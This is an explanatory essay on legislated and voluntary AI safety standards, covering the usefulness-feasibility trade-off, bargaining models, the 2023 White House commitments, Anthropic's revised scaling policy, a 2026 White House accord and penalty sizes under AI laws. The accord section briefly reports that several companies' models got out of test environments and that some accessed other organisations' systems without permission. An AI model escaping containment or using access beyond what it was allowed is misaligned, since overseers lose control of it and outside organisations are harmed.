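# Legislated and voluntary AI safety standards: how enforcement changes the trade-off between usefulness and feasibility

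## The trade-off between useful and feasible standards

An AI safety standard is a rule about how a company builds, tests, secures or releases its AI systems, meant to lower the risk that those systems cause serious harm. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies can adopt a standard voluntarily, or a legislature can make it binding.

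Whether AI safety standards are legislated or voluntary, those that would reduce risk the most tend to be the hardest to get adopted. Strict rules make companies spend money and time and limit what they can do, so companies resist them. People who work on AI policy call this the usefulness-feasibility trade-off, where usefulness is how much a standard would reduce risk once in place and feasibility is how likely it is to be adopted.

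The name comes from a short post on the online forum LessWrong. LessWrong's *AI Governance* index dates the post to 3 February 2023, more than five months before the Biden White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. The post describes the idea as simple and already common, and gives it a label.

They imagined a developer choosing between two standards. Under the strict one, an outside organisation audits the developer intensively every quarter, and the developer may not carry out a training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a certain size without strong evidence of safety. Under the lenient one, the developer audits itself, largely by methods it chooses, and has to tell an outside organisation only when its own auditing team finds something dangerous. The lenient standard involves less work, but the larger difference is that it lets the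 developer's own employees decide what counts as dangerous, whereas the strict standard requires the developer to convince an outsider before it trains a large model.

The writers did not think the trade-off always holds. They gave cybersecurity as an exception, because even a purely selfish company has reason to invest heavily in it, and the investment also lowers the risk of catastrophe. The company's interests probably overlap only partly with everyone else's. A selfish company will stop spending on security once another dollar saves it less than a dollar, but a stolen model could do far more harm to the rest of the world than to the company.

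In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a broader case for exceptions to the trade-off. They reject the assumption that safer AI development has to mean slower progress, and argue that some policies would reduce risk with little effect on innovation. Under their plan, governments would avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Companies would have little to oppose, but partly because the plan postpones the demanding step. If strict rules turn out to be necessary, governments will still face the trade-off.

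Persuasion can also make useful standards more feasible. Many leaders of AI companies have said they worry about catastrophe, so they are more likely to accept a measure if there is a clear argument that it reduces risk. This works less well when their main fear is not the one the measure's proponents have, such as deliberate misuse rather than accidents.

Government agencies, consultancies and the companies' own governance teams can all write standards, and a developer with a free choice will, other things equal, pick the one that restricts it least. Once it has adopted one, outside pressure may ease, and a stronger standard may then not be adopted. The post describes this crowding-out as a danger but gives no examples. It also speculates that too much effort was going into standards that are easy to accept but do little. Opinion can shift quickly after an accident or as clearer evidence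 accumulates, and a strict proposal that no developer would have considered a year earlier may then be very useful.

### Two replies about legislation

The post concerned rules that a developer might agree to. Two replies beneath it took up what changes when nobody needs the developer's agreement.

One respondent argued that law partly escapes the trade-off, because legislators have much less reason than companies to care how hard a standard is to follow. A company can decline to follow a voluntary standard it dislikes, but to stop a bill it has to persuade someone else. The respondent thought legislation was a real possibility as the public grew more alarmed by systems like ChatGPT, but added that legislators care whether a standard sounds good to the public, which is only indirectly connected with how useful it is. There is therefore no guarantee that the useful bills will be the ones that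 pass.

According to the other reply, legislation involves the same trade-off. Legislated standards are quite a bit more useful because they legally bind every company, including those that wouldn't volunteer. They are also harder to get. Legislators are focused on other issues, a good proposal may become a bad one as it moves through the legislature, and the political capital used could have gone to something else.

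The two replies can both be right. The more hopeful one concerns how fast the chance of adoption falls as a standard gets stricter, while the other concerns how high that chance is to begin with and what gets lost on the way to adoption. A legislature might be almost as willing to pass a severe AI bill as a mild one and still pass neither. The replies would conflict over lobbying. If companies can make legislators worry about the companies' costs, the chance of passing a law also falls steeply with strictness, and legislation loses some of the advantage that the more hopeful reply saw in it.

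### Voluntary standards, legislated standards and the forms in between

A voluntary standard is a safety rule that a company chooses to adopt and can abandon without legal penalty. Among frontier developers, the typical example is a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A legislated standard is a safety rule that a statute, or a regulator acting under one, makes binding on every company it covers. Here, "standard" includes both loose requirements, such as reasonable care, and precise rules, such as a speed limit, although lawyers sometimes use the word only for the former. Enforcement means detecting breaches of a rule and penalizing them.

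Companies can face strong pressure to follow a voluntary standard. Mark Nottingham, who works on Internet standards, quotes the saying "There are no standards police", meaning that nobody can penalise a company for violating even the requirements that a document marks as mandatory. Yet anyone who wants a website has to follow the conventions that browsers follow. He also points out that for each standard that succeeds in this way, hundreds are published and never catch on. The pressure in his example comes from interoperability, the need for one system to work with others, and most safety standards have nothing like it. A developer that skips an audit can still sell to everyone, so any pressure to comply has to come from customers, insurers, its own staff or the fear of legislation.

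Several arrangements fall between a company's private promise and a statute. A government can broker public commitments, as the White House did in 2023, with no penalty for breaking them except embarrassment. It can also buy only from companies that meet a standard, which leaves the others free to refuse and lose the sale. A statute can adopt a technical standard that a private body has already written, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The European Union often passes a law in general terms first, and standards bodies then supply the detail. Both methods spare legislators technical judgments that they are badly placed to make. A statute can also require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, while letting the developer decide what the framework contains.

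A standard is legislated, rather than voluntary, if companies face a legal penalty for abandoning it. A private technical standard therefore becomes legislated when a statute makes it binding, even if industry wrote all of it, while a company's commitment to a president remains voluntary.

### A formula for comparing the routes

Arguments about legislated and voluntary standards often compare an ideal version of one with the other as it actually exists. Zhang (2025) calls this the "nirvana approach" in *Nirvana AI Governance*, borrowing the term from the economist Harold Demsetz. Zhang criticizes some commentators for treating it as obvious that government controls risk better than companies' self-regulation does, without fully comparing the two.

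Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that voluntary consensus standards, which many kinds of participants develop through an open process, are the most promising "second-best" when practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach. That argument is fair as long as it also counts the practical constraints on voluntary standards, including companies that sign and then do not comply. Mueller and Yoo draw on the success of standards in earlier digital technologies. If Nottingham is right about where the pressure on companies comes from, the need for interoperability probably created some of the pressure to follow those standards, whereas a safety standard would need an enforcer to create it.

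A simple formula puts both routes on one scale:

value = A × S × C × U − K

**A** is the chance that the standard is adopted at all: that companies accept it or that a legislature passes it.

**S** is the share of a proposed rule's protective effect that survives dilution, which is the loss of effect between the drafters' proposal and the rule as it finally applies. If amendments and exemptions remove half the effect, S is 0.5.

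**C** is compliance times coverage. Coverage is the share of relevant companies to which the standard applies, and compliance is how far those companies follow it. A law has a C of 0.8 if it covers every company and they follow it 80% of the time, or if it covers 80% of companies and they follow it perfectly.

**U** (usefulness) is how much the standard would reduce risk if it applied in full to everyone. The unit is arbitrary, and in the examples below a strict standard scores 100.

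**K** is opportunity cost: what the same political effort, or the same legal space, could have achieved otherwise.

K is outside the product because most of it is incurred whether or not the campaign succeeds. For example, a year of staff time spent on a bill can't be recovered if the bill fails. Some opportunity costs arise only if the campaign succeeds, such as when a weak federal law overrides stronger state laws. K has to include the expected size of these costs.

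In these terms, the trade-off is that when either A or U rises, the other tends to fall. The more hopeful reply is, in effect, that this tendency is weaker for law. The sceptical reply is that law has a higher C, but also a low A, an S below 1 and a K above zero.

Legal force does not by itself make a standard useful. A licensing law is of little use, even if everyone complies, when the licence tests for the wrong thing. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), examines four common proposals (mandatory disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and warns that none of them is a cure-all. A regime may fail to remedy the risk that prompted it, which the brief calls regulatory mismatch, or it may conflict with society's other goals.

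Much of the criticism of American state bills has been about C. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, reviews several such objections. Kevin Frazier doubted that there would be enough independent auditors to check compliance with New York's RAISE Act. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had said of SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models, that its requirements were too vague, that states lacked the resources to enforce such a technical law, and that it might burden small open-source developers more than large closed ones. LawAI says these criticisms are not exactly wrong, but that they easily become objections to any law at all. They are still useful for estimating C. A shortage of auditors, for example, is a reason to put C at 0.4 instead of 0.8. That halves the product, but the bill still has to be compared with the alternatives, whose own C may be no better.

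### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. For the voluntary standards, S is 1, which assumes that companies adopt the text as written, and K is 0, which assumes that the effort has no better use.

| Option | A | S | C | U | K | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak voluntary standard | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Strict voluntary standard | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 2.5 |
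| Strict law | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict law after an incident | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 3 | 17 |

The weak voluntary standard scores higher than the strict one because the strict one is five times as useful but only one-eighteenth as likely to be adopted. Although dilution halves the law's effect and the law has an opportunity cost, it still scores twice as high as the strict voluntary standard, mostly because it is four times as likely to be adopted. The law does not score as high as the weak voluntary standard until a serious incident raises the law's chance of adoption from 0.2 to 0.5.

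The ranking depends far more on some inputs than on others. With everything else as in the table, the law's score equals the weak voluntary standard's when its chance of passing reaches 0.3, or when the share that survives dilution reaches 0.75. Better enforcement alone would not be enough, because perfect compliance by every company would raise the law's score only to 7. Setting the political effort, K, to zero would not be enough either, because the law would then score 8. On these figures, someone who wants the law to outscore the voluntary standard should focus on getting it passed intact before focusing on the size of the fines.

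The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the value of waiting. Suppose campaigners keep a strict bill ready and think an incident may happen before they have to decide whether to push it. If they put the chance of an incident at one in three, the bill's overall chance of passing is 0.3, which is enough to make it worth as much as the weak standard.

Setting K to zero favored the voluntary standards. If weak standards do crowd out strong ones, their K should include that loss. In the example, a law that passes is worth 40 points before costs (0.5 × 0.8 × 100). A weak standard that cut the law's chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce expected value by 4 points, so its own score would drop from 9 to 5, the same as the law's. Setting S to 1 also favored the voluntary standards, because a company can weaken its own policy without asking anybody.

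Multiplying the terms also assumes that protection grows in proportion to C, so that covering half the companies provides half the protection. That may be close enough for accidents that each company causes separately. The assumption fails badly if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe alone, because the companies outside a standard may then pose most of the risk, and covering the last few would matter more than the formula allows. S has a similar problem at the bottom of its range. One concern in the sceptical reply was that good proposals turn into bad ones. A law that pushed developers towards more dangerous practices would have an S below zero, so passing it would be worse than failing to pass it.

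## Why companies adopt voluntary standards and when they drop them

A voluntary standard costs a company money, and nobody can penalize the company for ignoring it. Since the 1990s, economists have studied why companies still adopt such standards for pollution control. Their main answer is that companies volunteer because they fear a law if they don't. If so, a voluntary standard can only be about as strict as the threat of a law allows, and companies will want to drop it when that threat fades.

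### Bargaining under the threat of law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) sets out the basic model. A regulator offers not to seek a law if a polluting company cuts its pollution to an agreed level. If the company refuses, the legislature may impose a stricter level or do nothing.

Call the agreed level of protection v, the level that a law would impose L, and the chance of a law p. The company accepts the deal if it costs no more than refusing would cost on average:

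cost of v ≤ p × cost of L

The regulator wants v to be at least p × L, the average level it would get by refusing a deal and pushing for the law.

Suppose the cost of a standard is the square of its level, so doubling the protection quadruples the cost. Suppose also that a law with a 25% chance of passing would impose a level of 10, at a cost of 100. If the company refuses a voluntary deal, its expected cost is 25. A voluntary level of 5 also costs 25, so the company will accept at most 5. The regulator can expect an average level of 2.5 from the law, so it will accept no less. Any level between 2.5 and 5 leaves both sides better off than they would expect to be without a deal.

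There is room for a deal because the cost of protection rises faster than its level. A 25% chance of a law requiring level 10 gives the same average protection as a guaranteed 2.5, but costs the company four times as much on average (25 rather than 6.25). If cost rose only in proportion to the level, the highest level the company would accept and the lowest the regulator would accept would both be 2.5. Voluntary deals also tend to let companies choose their own methods, which lowers the cost. If a rigid law cost 144 rather than 100, the company would accept a voluntary level of up to 6.

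Where the two sides settle depends on their bargaining power. A regulator that can make one final offer will get a deal close to 5, while a company that drafts the deal may keep it close to 2.5. Segerson and Miceli's working paper from the year before, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), showed that a mutually beneficial deal always exists when there is only one company, and that the deal is generally stricter when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the deal can reach the level that is best for society, though it won't necessarily do so.

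If the chance of a law then falls to 4%, refusing costs the company only 4 on average, so it will accept a level of 2 at most. The deals that made sense under the stronger threat were all at 2.5 or above, so the company now has a reason to leave any of them. If it had signed at 3, for example, complying would cost it 9, compared with an expected cost of 4 for refusing. Because there is no legal penalty for leaving a voluntary standard, the company will probably leave the standard or rewrite it to a level of 2 or below.

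Companies can also lobby to make a law less likely. In this example, lowering the chance from 25% to 4% saves the company 21, so it would pay up to 21 for lobbying that achieved this. If campaigners instead raise the chance from 4% to 25%, the strictest standard the company will volunteer for rises from 2 to 5, even if the law never passes. Comparing the law and the voluntary standard as separate options therefore undervalues campaigning for the law.

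This assumes that the company does what it agreed to do. If it agrees to a standard of 5 but does only half, the regulator gets 2.5, which is no better than pushing for the law, and the company pays 6.25 instead of 25. A company that plans to do only half could even agree to 10, the full level of the law, and still pay only 25. A strict standard is therefore weak evidence of protection unless somebody checks that the company follows it.

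Poor compliance with laws also weakens the threat of legislation. If a company expects to do only 80% of what a law requires, the law's effective level is 8 and its cost is 64. Refusing a deal then costs the company 16 on average, so it will volunteer for a standard no higher than level 4.

### Keeping the public from organising

The threat of legislation can also come from consumers. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, considered consumers who have to bear the cost of organising before they can get a law passed. Companies can discourage them by doing enough voluntarily that a campaign is no longer worth that cost.

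If a law would be worth 50 to consumers and a campaign certain to win it would cost them 30, they would gain 20 by campaigning. If companies volunteer protection worth 21, the law would add only 29, less than the campaign would cost, so consumers don't campaign. The companies have avoided the law by providing less than half the protection it would have, yet consumers are slightly better off than if they had campaigned. If campaigning cost only 10, companies would have to volunteer more than 40 to prevent it. Making political organisation cheaper can therefore improve voluntary standards, even if nobody organises.

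In the same article, Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that a rise in membership led companies to reduce their releases. This supports the theory, but places with many conservationists probably also have more customers, neighbours and employees who dislike pollution, and companies may have been responding to them.

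When several companies face the threat of a law, each would prefer that the others volunteer, because if enough of them cut pollution to prevent the law, those that did nothing escape it too. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) modelled an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax. They found that some companies still have a reason to take part, because they gain enough from avoiding the tax even when others free-ride.

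A voluntary agreement could prevent a law even if some companies don't join it. That may be fine for pollution, where a tonne that one company cuts makes up for a tonne that another emits. It is much more worrying for catastrophic AI accidents, because extra care at five developers doesn't make up for carelessness at a sixth, and the developer left out of the agreement could be the one that most needed a law.

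### Pressure from courts, staff and rivals

Companies have a reason to follow common safety practices even when no legislation requires them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford explained why in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which he wrote from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others were publishing safety frameworks. Courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do, so once a safety practice is common in an industry, a company that skips it is easier to sue. This also gives the industry as a whole a reason not to let expensive practices become normal.

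Wildeford also expects companies to fear public anger and government action if they break a promise, as long as people are paying attention. His own example shows how much this depends on public attention. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Although the original pressure came from staff rather than legislators, the case fits the threat model's prediction that companies make promises under pressure and drop them once keeping them would hurt the company more than breaking them.

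Competition makes this worse. Wildeford describes AI safety as a prisoner's dilemma: all companies would be better off if all were careful, but each gains an advantage by being less careful than the others. A law that binds every company removes that advantage, so it can help a company that wants to be careful as well as burden it. The simple bargaining model leaves out this benefit.

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

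In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models by trying to make them behave dangerously, which is known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run
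- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The companies said they intended to follow the voluntary commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities and take decisive action. President Biden later issued an executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. The commitments stayed in place, but nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

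Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. Much of the original text was too vague to score, such as the commitment to "generally" empower trust and safety teams. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers counted only information that companies had published themselves, so a company that said nothing scored zero.

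The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed much later. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on model weight security, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored points for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a government institute test their models. All 16 companies, however, had reported on their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues note that companies already have a market incentive to do this.

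The 53% figure is an unreliable estimate of how far companies complied. The true figure could be higher, because companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to disclose details of their security. It could also be lower, because the scoring was generous in places. Companies that made no audio or image models still got full marks for labelling audio and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

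The result for weight security is the hardest to interpret. Cybersecurity was supposed to be an exception to the usefulness-feasibility trade-off, because even a selfish company doesn't want anyone to steal its models. Some of the low scores probably reflect secrecy, and some of the companies hardly develop models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators, so some disclosure was possible. Outsiders can't tell whether the eleven companies that scored zero have bad security or good security that they kept secret.

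Even perfect information about the signatories wouldn't show how much the commitments achieved, because a company like OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without making commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies scored better than the next eight partly because their business practices already matched the commitments. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare companies that signed with similar companies that didn't.

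### Chemical companies and investment banks

The American chemical industry made such a comparison possible. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public was angry, and the industry might face much stricter regulation. Its main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. Every member had to adopt it.

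Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 at plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those at other chemical plants. They adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. They found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. At the time, the trade association that ran the programme did not require outside checks and had not expelled anyone for failing to comply. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the sake of their reputation and then do little.

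King and Lenox's comparison can't rule out every benefit. For example, it would understate the effect of Responsible Care if the programme also influenced companies outside it. Still, it is better evidence on conduct than anyone has for the 2023 AI commitments, because American law has required plants to report their toxic releases to the government since the late 1980s, and the government publishes the figures. King and Lenox could therefore check members and non-members against the same data, whereas Wang and colleagues had to rely on whatever AI companies chose to publish.

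The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, ran a voluntary programme with much closer supervision. In 2004 no regulator supervised any of the five big independent investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) as a whole group, and no American statute let the SEC impose such supervision. But the European Union had decided that foreign financial groups operating there needed group-wide supervision, either from an equivalent regulator at home or from a European one. The SEC offered to supervise the five banks if they agreed, and it let their brokerage arms use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. All five joined. The threat-of-law model explains this well, except that the threat came from another jurisdiction and the SEC added an incentive.

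The programme lasted four years. In March 2008 Bear Stearns nearly went bankrupt, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. That September Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and the remaining two banks became bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve's compulsory supervision. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, then ended the programme. He said the previous six months had made it abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work, and that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the programme from the beginning.

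None of the five banks had left before the crisis, so if Cox was right, the damage came from the possibility of leaving. Supervisors may hesitate to demand anything a bank would hate if they know it can leave. Similarly, a company may adopt a voluntary standard it dislikes because it fears a law.

But Cox had an interest in blaming the programme's design. In the same week, the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency's staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns and had not acted on them. Compulsory federal supervision also failed that month at Washington Mutual, a large savings bank. The freedom to leave probably contributed to the programme's weakness, but it is hard to say how much.

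### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have the same freedom with their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required certain safeguards if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way, and committed Anthropic to delaying the training or release of models until those safeguards were in place. This commitment didn't depend on what other developers were doing.

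In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version relies more on transparency. Anthropic promises to publish information about the risks of its systems, describe the safeguards the whole industry would need to keep risks low, and invite outside experts to assess its reasoning.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's new policy, had promoted if-then commitments for several years. He says he always expected them to work mainly through government. Company policies would show what was practical, people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree on conditional rules, and governments could then make those rules a minimum standard for the whole industry. But there was far less political will to slow AI down for safety than he had hoped. He says he always regarded the original policy as a first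 version, and he thinks a new kind of policy should be expected to change a great deal. He also thinks the old rules created bad incentives inside the company, because declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have severe consequences.

Karnofsky's critics reply that a promise a company can revise whenever it likes is not a commitment. They say Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea when the time came, and that the policy should have said so. Some of them recall Anthropic employees describing the policy as a way for the company to bind its future decisions, and say that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also notes that his earlier writing discussed escape clauses, which would let a company stop complying if a less careful rival was about to overtake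 it. The critics answer that Anthropic could easily have put such a clause in its policy and didn't.

The critics seem right about the wording. "We will pause" is a much stronger promise than "we will pause if our competitors do", and readers could not be expected to assume the condition. A conditional promise would have looked weaker in 2023, but it would have been easier to keep, so it might have lasted longer. Legislators and Anthropic's own staff would also have had a more accurate idea of what they could count on.

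Karnofsky's explanation still fits the economics of the threat model, but Anthropic also wanted its policy to lead to regulation, so a lower chance of regulation weakened that hope as well as the threat. If a law would soon impose the same pause on everybody, pausing might set Anthropic back a few months, whereas pausing alone could make it lose its place at the frontier. Promising to stop at dangerous capability thresholds required little sacrifice in 2023, when they were some way off, but the promise became harder to keep as models improved.

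Some critics object that this account treats political will as beyond AI companies' influence. The leaders of those companies can affect it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. As with lobbying, this means the chance of a law depends partly on the companies it would bind. It is too early to say that the plan to turn company policies into a minimum standard has failed completely, because some state laws now build on company frameworks.

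### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) states that Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission.

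The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor** or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
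- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the auditors and the staff who run the controls, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the accord, which top tech firms signed to police their own AI development, set no penalties and no timeline. Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility that the steps in it might eventually become law, but Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of those steps or had previously promised to.

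The accord had little threat of federal law behind it. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would never stifle the technology's growth. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed and Congress was deadlocked over. The threat model predicts an undemanding standard here, especially if a company drafts it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly came up with the accord and circulated the draft. The accord has each company run its own controls and sends the auditor's reports to a committee of the company's board.

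The model is worse at explaining why the companies signed at all. They may have signed partly because the accord required little change, since they already did some of what it describes. They also had worries besides federal law. State legislatures were passing their own AI laws, the incidents had alarmed the public, and OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit over one of them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling reporters that the accord was only "a start". A company might sign a weak agreement because it wants stricter rules and hopes to build on it, or because it hopes that nothing more will follow.

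Six companies signed the accord, compared with 16 for the earlier White House commitments. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but did not sign. Both companies had been among the first seven to sign the White House commitments in 2023, and both were among the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study. If the accord makes a law less likely, Microsoft and Amazon will also benefit, even though they didn't sign.

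On 3 December the administration and the six signatories agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
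| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues had criticised as vague, because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December. The wording is softer for the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to have meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All five pledges remain voluntary, and the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has reported on anything.

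## What enforcement adds to a standard

If a company that signed the White House accord still has no outside auditor on 1 January, nobody can fine it. If Congress had put the same promise into a statute, Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign, would need auditors too. Any company without an auditor would risk a penalty, and each would have reason to expect its rivals were also paying for audits.

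A law can have one of these effects without the others. A statute without penalties would still cover Microsoft and Amazon, but they would risk only embarrassment by ignoring it. Even if the penalties were heavy, the statute might leave out the companies that most need it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, penalizes only "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A reckless start-up with a very capable model but little revenue therefore faces no penalty under it.

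The assurance that rivals will comply matters because of the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described. In a simple example, two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 8 if both are careless, because accidents put customers off. If only one is careful, it earns 5 and its careless rival earns 12. Without a law, each developer earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. A law that penalizes carelessness by more than 3 on average makes being careful more profitable in both cases.

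An average penalty of 2.5 makes both companies careful only if each expects the other to comply. If its rival is careful, a company earns 10 by being careful and 9.5 by being careless. If its rival is careless, it earns 5 by being careful and 5.5 by being careless. Convincing each company that the other will comply can therefore make both careful without a higher penalty.

### When a penalty deters

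The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated breaking a rule as a choice that people make by comparing costs and benefits. In the simplest version of his theory, a company complies when

p × F > g

where p is the chance that a breach leads to a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and g is what the company gains from the breach. The chance p is smaller than the chance of detection alone, because an enforcer also has to bring a case and win it. If somebody notices 10% of breaches, the enforcer sues over half of those and wins 80% of its cases, p is only 4%.

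Becker pointed out that governments can often deter more cheaply by raising the penalty, F, than by raising the probability of detection, p, since inspectors cost money and a larger fine costs the government very little. A penalty ten times as large makes up for a probability of detection one-tenth as high. But if a statute caps the penalty, even certain detection won't deter a breach that is worth more than the cap.

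Companies often comply more than this theory predicts. The economist Winston Harrington noted in 1988 that American pollution regulators rarely inspected plants and fined them even less often, yet most plants obeyed the rules most of the time. He suggested that regulators could achieve this by watching past offenders more closely, which would give plants another reason to avoid violations. Managers may also obey laws out of habit or principle. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing penalties than for predicting how many companies will comply.

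### Maximum penalties under AI laws

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Only California's Attorney General can sue under the penalty section, which appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or not complying with its own safety framework.

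New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher maximum for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. South Korea's AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

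The table applies these maximums to a company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $95,000 a minute. The last column assumes that one breach in ten leads to the maximum penalty.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the company takes to earn it | Average penalty at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | About 32 minutes | $300,000 |
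| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | About 11 days | $150 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | About 13 seconds | About $2,000 |

Suppose a company has promised a month of extra testing before it releases a new model, and the delay would cost it $500 million. If the maximum penalty were $1 million, the company would save money by skipping the tests even if the Attorney General were certain to find out and win. If the maximum were $1.5 billion, it could expect to save money only if the chance of receiving that penalty were below one in three. At a 10% chance, neither fine alone would deter the company.

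Courts might find several violations in one episode, which would raise the total. But California would have to prove 1,500 violations, each serious enough for the maximum penalty, to match the largest fine this company could face in Europe.

A small penalty can still enforce a requirement that costs little to meet. If a report on a new model costs $60,000 to write, an average penalty of $100,000 is enough reason to publish it. Most of what SB 53 requires costs little.

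SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which can be very expensive, as keeping Anthropic's former promise to pause could have been. However, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can legally remove a promise it no longer wants to keep. The law therefore mainly penalises companies that break a promise while it is still in their published framework. This makes frameworks more trustworthy while they are in force, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

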